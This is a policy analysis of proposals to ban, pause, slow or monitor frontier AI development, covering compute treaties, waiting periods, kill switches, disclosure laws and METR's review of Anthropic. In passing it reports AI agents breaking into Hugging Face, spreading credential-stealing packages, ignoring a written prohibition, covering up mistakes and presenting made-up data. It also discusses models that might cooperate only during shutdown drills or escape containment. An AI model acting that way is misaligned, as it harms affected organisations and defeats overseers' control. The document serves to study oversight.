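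The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on September 3, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI has since shelved a model and Anthropic has postponed a training run, so the charge is less fair than it was, but both companies decided for themselves when to stop and for how long.

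A broader coalition had already called for a conditional ban in a one-sentence statement launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. It had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 percent of Americans in the institute's own poll wanted developers to hold off until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable.

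Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, said it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The proposal puts the legal burden of proof on developers, which amounts to a ban until somebody knows how to meet it.

Other advocates would limit chips and computing power, which inspectors can measure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to be disastrous. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

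The ceiling is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in most American bills. It is also lower than the compute used to train some models that people already run on their own machines, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would let people keep using existing models and would make exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but it would stop companies from training better general-purpose models.

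Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) or the equivalent, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggested a lower limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an unmonitored group with 16 chips could train a small model (10^22 operations) in 18 days, but would need about five years to train a prohibited one (10^24 operations).

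This margin shrinks as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 16 chips five years to train today will take the same chips about 200 days two years from now, and about 22 days four years from now. A single invention can have the same effect with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

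The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Narrow restrictions would be hard to write, because a method that makes a weather model cheaper to train may do the same for a language model.

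Officials would also have to find the chips that companies already own, using sales records, electricity consumption and surprise inspections. Asking owners to come forward would not be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some.

### Starting broad and trimming later

Advocates of such low limits know that the limits would stop many harmless projects. They argue that under deep uncertainty the law should start with a limit that is clearly too low and raise it as knowledge improves. Suppose models become dangerous somewhere between 10^25 and 10^28 operations. If legislators set the limit at 10^24 and researchers later show that models of 10^25 are safe, officials can raise it, and the loss is a few years of benefits. If legislators set it at 10^27 and the danger begins at 10^26, they may find out only after several companies have built dangerous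 models and one has published the weights.

Waiting for a better definition also makes enforcement harder. Companies will have bought more chips by then, and governments may have built secret facilities. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, officials have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspections.

The FRONTIER Act allows its compute threshold to be raised but not lowered. That would suit this approach if the threshold started low, because every later change would then narrow the law's coverage. But the bill sets a high initial threshold of 10^26.

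The argument depends on someone being willing and able to narrow the ban later. Nobody can test a model that hasn't been built, so officials would have to judge its safety by extrapolating from smaller models. The people who distrust that method are often the same people who wanted a low threshold for the ban.

### Delay

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would slow development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five elements for a law:

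- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before it helped to build the next one.
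- The government could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Most items on this list still require someone to judge whether a model is safe enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block models but sees no way to avoid contested judgment calls, given the state of the science. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

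The waiting period avoids these difficulties because it depends on a date. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Safety research with the new model could start immediately, and the wait itself would not prevent customers from using it. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. People would have time to study each model before using it to help design its successor.

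Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model estimates how much such measures would delay AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

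| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The six-week training delay does much less. In the model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be true, because a six-week delay can remove much of a company's lead over its competitors without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

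A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new generation of models. Suppose researchers work two-thirds as fast with the previous model as they would with the new one. They then lose 20 days of progress during a 60-day wait, and 120 days over six generations. If all research stopped during each wait, they would lose 360 days, which is about the delay Amodei seemed to have in mind in September when he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the initial length set in the statute.

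The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks all this is far too little (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He imagines a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour won't save the driver, who needs to stop. The comparison is fair for people who can't see the danger coming, but it leaves out competing AI developers.

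Whether a waiting period improves safety depends on what examiners can learn during it. They could probably find a flaw like the overt sabotage that Anthropic's auditor detected within hours. But the Claude break-in of January 2026 became known only in August, long after a 90-day wait would have ended.

An inspector could enforce the wait by comparing the date training finished with records of every research job that used the new model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's version has no such check. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and the essay doesn't mention anyone who would log or publish the new model's use during the 14 days. The blog's author still believes there was some delay, because the company also disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

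A statute could require the records, but the exemption for safety work would still be easy to abuse. Research that teaches a model to follow complicated instructions may make it both safer and more useful, and the company would decide whether to call it safety work. A developer could also split one large advance into ten small ones, none of them "significantly" greater than the last. The forecasts make the favorable assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement.

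### Conduct

Milder rules let a company build the system but govern how it does so. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain a way to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or other limits in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company without a working switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order could owe up to $20 million. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents to cover.

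Even the larger fine may be too small. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by turning off its main product.

An inspector can order a shutdown drill and time how long the last copy of a model takes to stop, without judging the model's aims. But a model that recognizes a drill might cooperate only for the drill, so the off switch should cut the power or the network connection rather than rely on the model to obey. Tech Trenches describes a similar problem with a coding agent that ignored a prohibition written in capital letters and twice uploaded its work to a shared server. A block in the software would have prevented the uploads.

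An off switch is also useless until somebody knows something is wrong. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach in July, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A developer can't switch off copies that thieves have stolen or users have downloaded.

Customers lose a useful service when officials act too broadly or by mistake. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month. Roll Call doesn't report what the interruption cost, but any business that had built a product on those models would have suddenly lost that product.

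Containment is meant to prevent the emergency. A law could require developers to train and test their most capable models on machines with no route to the internet, and an inspector could check by trying to reach an outside address from one of them. The models couldn't practice on live websites, but a developer could let them practice on stored copies. This duty becomes harder to meet as models improve at hacking, because an enclosure that held last year's model may not hold the next one. But the developer can test the enclosure by telling a model to break out, and because this tests capability, the result is easier to interpret than that of an alignment test.

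Security for model weights has the widest support, because stolen weights are dangerous whether the model is aligned or not. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also set up isolated computing clusters for sensitive models and began to replace outside software with its own, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Many of the issues may have been trivial, but Anthropic had long worried about theft and still found that many, so its competitors would probably find plenty more if a law made them look. An inspector could place a dummy file beside the weights and hire people to try to steal it at an unannounced time, which would make it harder for companies to prepare only for the inspection.

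None of these duties prevents a company from building a system nobody can control. Casar made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and repeated his call for a ban.

### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, a pause of several years would lead to many deaths that resuming development could not undo.

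Supporters of a pause reply that AI could keep doing what it already does. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and it could continue to under MIRI's treaty. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. That argument is plausible for software and office work, where many firms haven't yet adopted existing models. It is less convincing for science, where the newest models do things their predecessors couldn't. In 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which an earlier pause might have prevented.

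A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose a one-year pause costs $500 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. If that chance is 10 percent, as MIRI says many experts believe, a year of alignment work has to remove only a twentieth of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would reject the pause even if it removed all of the risk. Optimists about AI's benefits can therefore support a pause, if they also think researchers would use the time well.

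A pause is much less useful if a rival uses the time to catch up. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that even a joint pause would last only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it on everyone else.

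Both sides agree that the United States can't pause for long alone. A 60-day waiting period, which delays superintelligence by about four months in the forecast, fits within the American lead, but a ten-year halt doesn't. They disagree about whether China would accept a deal. Lifland would pause at once to show China that the United States is serious, try hard to negotiate, and, if the talks failed, resume as slowly as the competition allowed. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make the risk manageable, and wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined.

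The early signs are not encouraging. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But that plan would keep American export controls on chips, and Xi might respond differently to a treaty that bound both countries equally. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Some experts have changed their views more than their governments have. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

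### How a ban ends

Legislators can impose a ban without a verdict on alignment, but they usually need one to lift it. The superintelligence statement requires a scientific consensus before its ban is lifted, and experts today can't agree on whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave produce meaningful evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including that the alignment field has years of success at solving its problems and an established consensus that its methods work. They accept that this may take decades. It could take longer, since researchers can't show that a method works on very powerful systems without building some.

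The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once the new agency had rules and a review process. This administrative condition is easier to verify but has little to do with safety. A hostile Congress could prolong the pause by not funding the agency, and a hasty administration could end it with a few pages of weak rules, in either case without anyone having learned anything about alignment.

Legislators could instead give a pause an expiry date, so that it would continue only if they voted for it again. This would prevent a temporary rule from becoming permanent through neglect, as simple rules in other fields sometimes have. But if Congress were deadlocked, the pause would lapse however bad the evidence looked. An expiry date therefore suits a legislature that fears delay more than catastrophe, while one that fears catastrophe more would want the pause to last until it voted to end it.

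Chip limits could also become permanent, because a government that tracks computers and interviews researchers may not want to give up those powers. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse them. They answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to democracy. That reply assumes that superintelligence is near and that someone could control it, so it won't persuade people who doubt either.

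Each of these rules also has a definition problem. A ban has to define superintelligence, a waiting period has to define a significant advance, and a kill-switch law has to define an emergency. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding, in which case a reliable alignment test wouldn't be enough. But the proposal has no numerical threshold, as Tech Trenches notes, and there is no accepted scale on which to set one. The problem is smallest for rules about chips, dates and locked servers, because an official can apply them without deciding how intelligent or dangerous a system is.

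### Who gains from the November plan

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small custom models can't. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August he had compared an earlier proposal for testing before release to a motor vehicle office where every model would wait in line, and had predicted that China would win as a result.

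The objection about small models mostly doesn't apply to the plan, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The critics quoted by Ya Libnan have the opposite concern, that small models anyone can download and modify are dangerous too. Tech Trenches makes a better version of the objection, arguing that a company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators as the leaders with a fraction of their money. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $500 million.

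Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some reason for suspicion. In October, Tech Trenches reports, journalists obtained a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and let the government halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Two days after the full text surfaced, the company said it would revise the language on state laws, and Amodei wrote in a November essay that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Legislators can adopt a waiting period without overriding state law, so they don't have to settle which document reflects the company's real wishes.

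The waiting period is also the part of the plan that protects the leading companies least. The company with the strongest new model could not use it in its research for two or three months, while a competitor a few months behind kept using its own best model. The leader would lose part of its advantage, and the competitor would only have to keep records. Fixed costs are a much stronger objection to audits and resident evaluators than to the waiting period.

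According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. This is a good reason to be wary of a general power to block models, which an official could use to punish a critic or favor a friend. The objection is weaker against a fixed waiting period, which would last the same number of days whoever was in office. The agency's discretion to lengthen the wait would again let officials punish or favor particular companies, so Congress might set a maximum or require the agency to apply any extension to every company.

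## Laws that collect evidence first and tighten later

A waiting period gives examiners two or three months to study one model. California, New York and Illinois instead gather evidence more slowly, by requiring developers to disclose what they know about their models now. Their legislatures can write stricter and more precise rules once the risks are clearer. The European Union's rules go further but also rely heavily on what developers report.

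The strategy responds to the Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, a government could control it easily but doesn't know where it will do harm. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and controlling it is expensive. A city could easily have kept cars out of its center in 1905, but few people foresaw the traffic. Legislators who require disclosure hope to learn which rules AI needs before those rules become too hard to impose.

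### Why Anthropic wanted disclosure first

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains why Anthropic had favored collecting evidence first. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought future models might act dangerously on their own or help people make biological weapons. But it didn't know what form the risks would take, how best to test for them or how to reduce them. A law written then could have burdened companies with pointless duties and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents, so that later laws could address risks people had observed.

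By June, Amodei thought that time had come, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much a frontier model could threaten computer security. Anthropic now proposes mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

In a footnote, Amodei writes that a company that fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models will very likely spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on requirements of little value, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own voluntary safety policy.

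Amodei runs a company that such requirements would bind. He names no requirement and gives no calculation, so 95 percent probably means "nearly all" rather than a measured share. But he is one of the few people who have tried to write safety rules for models that don't exist yet, and admitting that his own rules misfired isn't flattering. His remark is fairly good evidence against long lists of requirements, but much weaker evidence against a short rule, such as a limit on chips, because a company can't waste much effort complying with a single requirement.

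After two years of waiting, the risks are clearer but not much easier to detect. The break-ins of 2026 showed legislators that models can escape from test environments and attack other companies, though they didn't give them a reliable test of alignment.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts, protect whistleblowers, build the capacity to test models, and write definitions that officials can update more quickly than legislators can amend a statute. They argue that this would cost taxpayers money but impose negligible burdens on companies. Institutions take years to build, so a government that starts after the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

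Winter and Bullock also assume that the benefits of very powerful AI will likely outweigh its risks. Someone who expects a catastrophe would object that their plan lets companies keep building the dangerous system while officials learn about it. Winter and Bullock could reply that a government would need the same experts and powers to enforce a ban.

### What developers have to disclose

| Law | Main disclosure duties | Main weakness |
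|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports; report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Most incidents count only after serious harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports, much as in California | Duties begin only in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California and New York, with third-party audits | Few auditors have the necessary skills |
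| EU AI Act | Technical documentation; for models with systemic risk, reports of serious incidents | Unclear definition of a serious incident |

SB 53 was a compromise after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and legislators weakened it further before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the late changes: some kinds of incident would count only if they caused harm, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which a company with revenue of $100 million a day takes in about every 15 minutes.

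New York's legislators began with a more ambitious bill, which would have prohibited releasing a model if it created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." Frazier (2025) criticized this version in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, expecting developers to respond with ever-longer test reports that might amount to "accountability theatre" and warning that the state would have trouble finding competent auditors. A short-staffed attorney general might also pursue small laboratories, which have fewer lawyers, instead of the largest ones. Disclosure laws reduce the problem of vague standards, since an official can see whether a company has published a plan, but someone still has to read the plan and notice what it omits.

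### What the duties have produced

Incident reports should be the most useful product of these laws, because they describe what happened rather than what a company promises to do. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the whole duty depends on how one reads "serious incidents."

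The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this list for AI systems with a particular purpose and never adapted it after adding rules for general-purpose models. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report the July break-in.

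The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that extend the phrase to serious cybersecurity breaches, and the voluntary Code of Practice has similar wording, but neither binds a court. The Act also may not cover a model that a company has never put on the European market. An internal OpenAI model was the main cause of the break-in, so the duty may have applied only because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part.

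OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason for not reporting. The AI Office therefore can't treat the number of reports it receives as the number of incidents, though these cases are too few to establish how often developers fail to report.

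California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. A developer need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft causes death or injury, so a foreign government could steal them without the developer having to report it. When an incident qualifies, LawAI notes, the developer has to give the state little more than the date, the reason it qualifies and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation or a second report.

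The California Legislature's text of SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the public sees less than the state does. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year, but only from January 2027. Regulators have also had little time to enforce the rules, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until that August.

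Much of what legislators learned in 2026 came from companies that chose to publish it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and in September it released six reports of misaligned agents covering up mistakes or presenting made-up data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. This openness deserves some credit, but a company may disclose less when a rival can use the information or a lawsuit is under way, and those may be the cases a regulator most needs to hear about.

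### What outsiders learned at Anthropic

A company can also let outsiders examine its work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that estimate very uncertain too.

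Outsiders could hardly have found this on their own. Part of the evidence came from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that anyone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

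METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The understatement concerned a safety threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic set the threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and that by then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found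 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the full statement. McCandlish admitted that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, but publishing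 the evidence could still speed up the development that worries METR. A statute could require that government examiners receive the unredacted version, and the public would then have to trust them instead of METR.

The terms of an invitation can also change from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. As long as companies hold a veto, the reviews that are published may be more favorable than those that are not. METR (2026) did criticize Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

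### How a law can change as evidence arrives

S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Congress, would make the government collect the evidence itself. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would set up a testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer who refused could not deploy the system and would owe at least $1 million a day.

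The prohibition would apply only to developers who don't take part, so a model that does badly on every test could still go on sale. This is a weakness if the model is dangerous, but it also lets the program operate before anyone has a reliable test of alignment. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results, and then update the plan every year. If Congress had enacted the bill on the day Hawley introduced it, September 29, 2025, the plan would have been due on September 24, 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Congress would have had test data to consult in its autumn negotiations, though the bill would not have required it to act on the plan.

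The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This sunset clause has the same weakness as an expiry date on a pause, since the testing would lapse if legislators couldn't agree. Drafters could reverse the default so that deadlock leads to more oversight of AI. For example, a law might require only disclosure for three years, then make outside tests compulsory unless Congress voted to keep the lighter rule.

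Legislators can also let officials revise a law's details. S. 2938 would let the Secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law, which is about as hard as passing a new bill. LawAI's proposal would let California's emergency office add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. This would be faster than passing a bill if the office acted promptly, but Frazier points out that California's privacy agency missed critical rule-making deadlines and had to delay enforcing some provisions.

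SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025). However, the break-ins were the immediate reason the state reconsidered the law in 2026. A yearly review is still worth having because it makes someone responsible for looking for problems even in years without such incidents.

A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that brings stricter rules into force without another vote. Anthropic's threshold works like one. The main difficulty is telling whether the company has crossed it, because the threshold is 2 and METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also revised the threshold in the same August report in which it judged its models against it. A statutory trigger would prevent a company from changing its own threshold. Legislators could deal with the uncertainty by applying the stricter rules unless the developer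 shows that its acceleration is below the threshold.

Events are better triggers for stricter rules than estimates are. LawAI wants developers to report certain events whether or not harm follows, such as when a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own. An investigator can establish that a model entered somebody else's network without knowing the model's goal. But if reporting such events brings stricter rules, developers have a reason not to look for them, so LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

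Legislators who use a trigger have to write the stricter rule before the event that brings it into force, so they still need to know what the rule should require. Triggers suit rules on containment, security and waiting periods, which officials can enforce without judging whether a system is aligned.

### Whether warnings arrive in time

Everything so far assumes that smaller incidents come before a catastrophe and that legislatures respond to them. Suppose serious but recoverable incidents happen ten times as often as catastrophes, independently and at steady rates. The chance that at least one incident comes before the first catastrophe is 10/11, or 91 percent. If legislators act only after three incidents, the chance that all three come first is 75 percent. If developers also report only half the incidents, legislators see five for every catastrophe, and the chance falls to 58 percent.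 Good reporting therefore matters more when legislators need to see more incidents before they act.

The real ratio of warnings to catastrophes is unknown and surely differs between dangers. It seems fairly high for cyberattacks, since there were several break-ins in 2026 and no catastrophe. It could be close to zero for a model that hides its aims and behaves well until it can achieve them. Amodei says biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the harm could be far greater. The first attack with an engineered pathogen could be catastrophic, with no smaller attack before it as a warning.

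California is the best available test of whether legislatures respond to new evidence. SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to have outside safety audits and a kill switch. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing in his veto message that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science," according to R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation. On September 18, 2026, after the break-ins, he ordered state agencies to consider similar measures and a broader definition of reportable incidents.

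*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the agencies' recommendations, which appeared on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the Sanders–Casar bill targets too.

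Supporters of collecting evidence first can point out that California got its evidence before a disaster and reacted within months. But the bill Newsom vetoed already included audits and a means of shutdown. For those measures, two more years mostly changed how willing he was to act. The evidence did more to improve the definition of an incident, because the break-ins exposed a gap that few people had noticed.

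The November proposals still need legislation. Even under bills that Newsom has already signed, the state doesn't have to publish its criteria for independent verifiers until May 2027 or complete key work on its registry of auditors until December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The December deadline is 17 months after the Hugging Face break-in. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the earlier pace, they will make about as much progress in those 17 months as they would have made in 34 months before. Congress has the same evidence but has not held a floor vote on any frontier-safety bill.

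The proposed cap on self-improvement will be the hardest part to write because it requires measuring how much of a company's progress comes from its own AI. METR's figure of roughly 80 percent is very uncertain and rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. California would first need the power to see that evidence, which is a good reason to pass a stronger disclosure requirement before the cap.

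## What simple and detailed rules have done in other fields

California's proposed cap on self-improvement would be new, but legislators have often had to separate dangerous things from useful ones before anyone understood the danger well. Their rules on bank capital, car exhaust, carcinogens in food, embryo research and hazardous pathogens are old enough to judge by their results.

### Bank capital

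A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything and repaid its debts. If capital is 3 percent of assets, the bank fails when its assets lose more than 3 percent of their value, so regulators set a minimum. A leverage ratio compares capital with all the bank's assets, while a risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, banks counted corporate loans in full and mortgages at half, and needed capital worth 8 percent of the weighted total. A $100 corporate loan therefore required $8 of capital and a $100 mortgage required $4. A leverage ratio of 5 percent would require $5 for either.

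Bank regulators weight loans by risk because some, such as mortgages, are usually safer than others, such as corporate loans, and they kept refining those weights. Basel I was 30 pages long. Its 2004 successor, Basel II, had 347 pages and let large banks estimate risks with their own models. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), the Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros argued that this added complexity was a mistake. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays constant, without solving any equations, and they thought regulators might also do better with a simple rule. A large bank's capital calculation had grown from a handful of steps to several million, while a typical model of loan losses relied on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of crisis and recovery.

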